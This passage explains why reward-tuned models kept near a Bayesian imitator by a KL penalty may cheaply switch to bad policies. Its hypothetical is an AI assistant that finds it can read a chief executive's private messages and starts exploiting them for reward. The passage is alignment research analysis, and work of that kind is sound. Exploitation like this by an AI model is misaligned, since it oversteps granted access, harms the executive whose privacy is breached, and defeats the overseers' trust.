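Suppose an AI assistant imitates an honest secretary, and one day finds that it can read the chief executive's private messages. Nothing in its training data shows what the secretary would do. The imitation therefore gives some small weight $w$ to the hypothesis that she would exploit the messages from then on, a policy we can call $\pi'$. Because the imitation is a weighted average that includes $\pi'$, it gives every sequence of actions at least $w$ times the probability that $\pi'$ gives it. This means that

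$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}})\le\log\frac{1}{w}$$

where $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the imitation. If $w$ is one in a million, switching to $\pi'$ costs at most 13.8 nats, no matter how long the assistant keeps it up. The divergence from the real secretary would be infinite, because she would never do it.

The penalty for switching stays fixed because the imitation treats the assistant's own actions as evidence about the secretary, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. After the assistant misuses a few messages, the imitation assigns high probability to more misuse, so continuing adds almost no penalty. The reward, however, may keep growing. With $\beta=0.1$, switching is worthwhile once it adds about 1.4 to the total reward. A simple policy incurs an especially small penalty because a Bayesian imitator gives more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions.

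The inequality holds, but it is uncertain how much it matters for current models. These models aren't exact Bayesian imitators, and their training may never discover such a policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a reward and a KL penalty, and found behaviour that makes their theory plausibly relevant in practice. They accept that today's systems are too weak to show the exact failure they predict.

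Checking a tuned model on ordinary text wouldn't reveal the problem. Participants in the forum discussion cite evidence that post-training leaves a model's predictions on pretraining text almost unchanged, but the model could still change a lot in situations that the text doesn't cover. Small steps can also add up. If a developer makes each tuned model the reference for the next, ten rounds at $\beta=1$ have the same solution as one round at $\beta=0.1$.

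Cohen, Hutter and colleagues suggest changing the instruction to "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which means keeping the tuned model close to the cautious imitator that asks for help. If the secretary would never exploit the messages under even one plausible hypothesis, that imitator gives the action a probability of zero, and no reward can outweigh the penalty for taking it. However, the assistant would ask for help most often in unfamiliar situations, including those where people would most like to rely on a system that knows more than they do.
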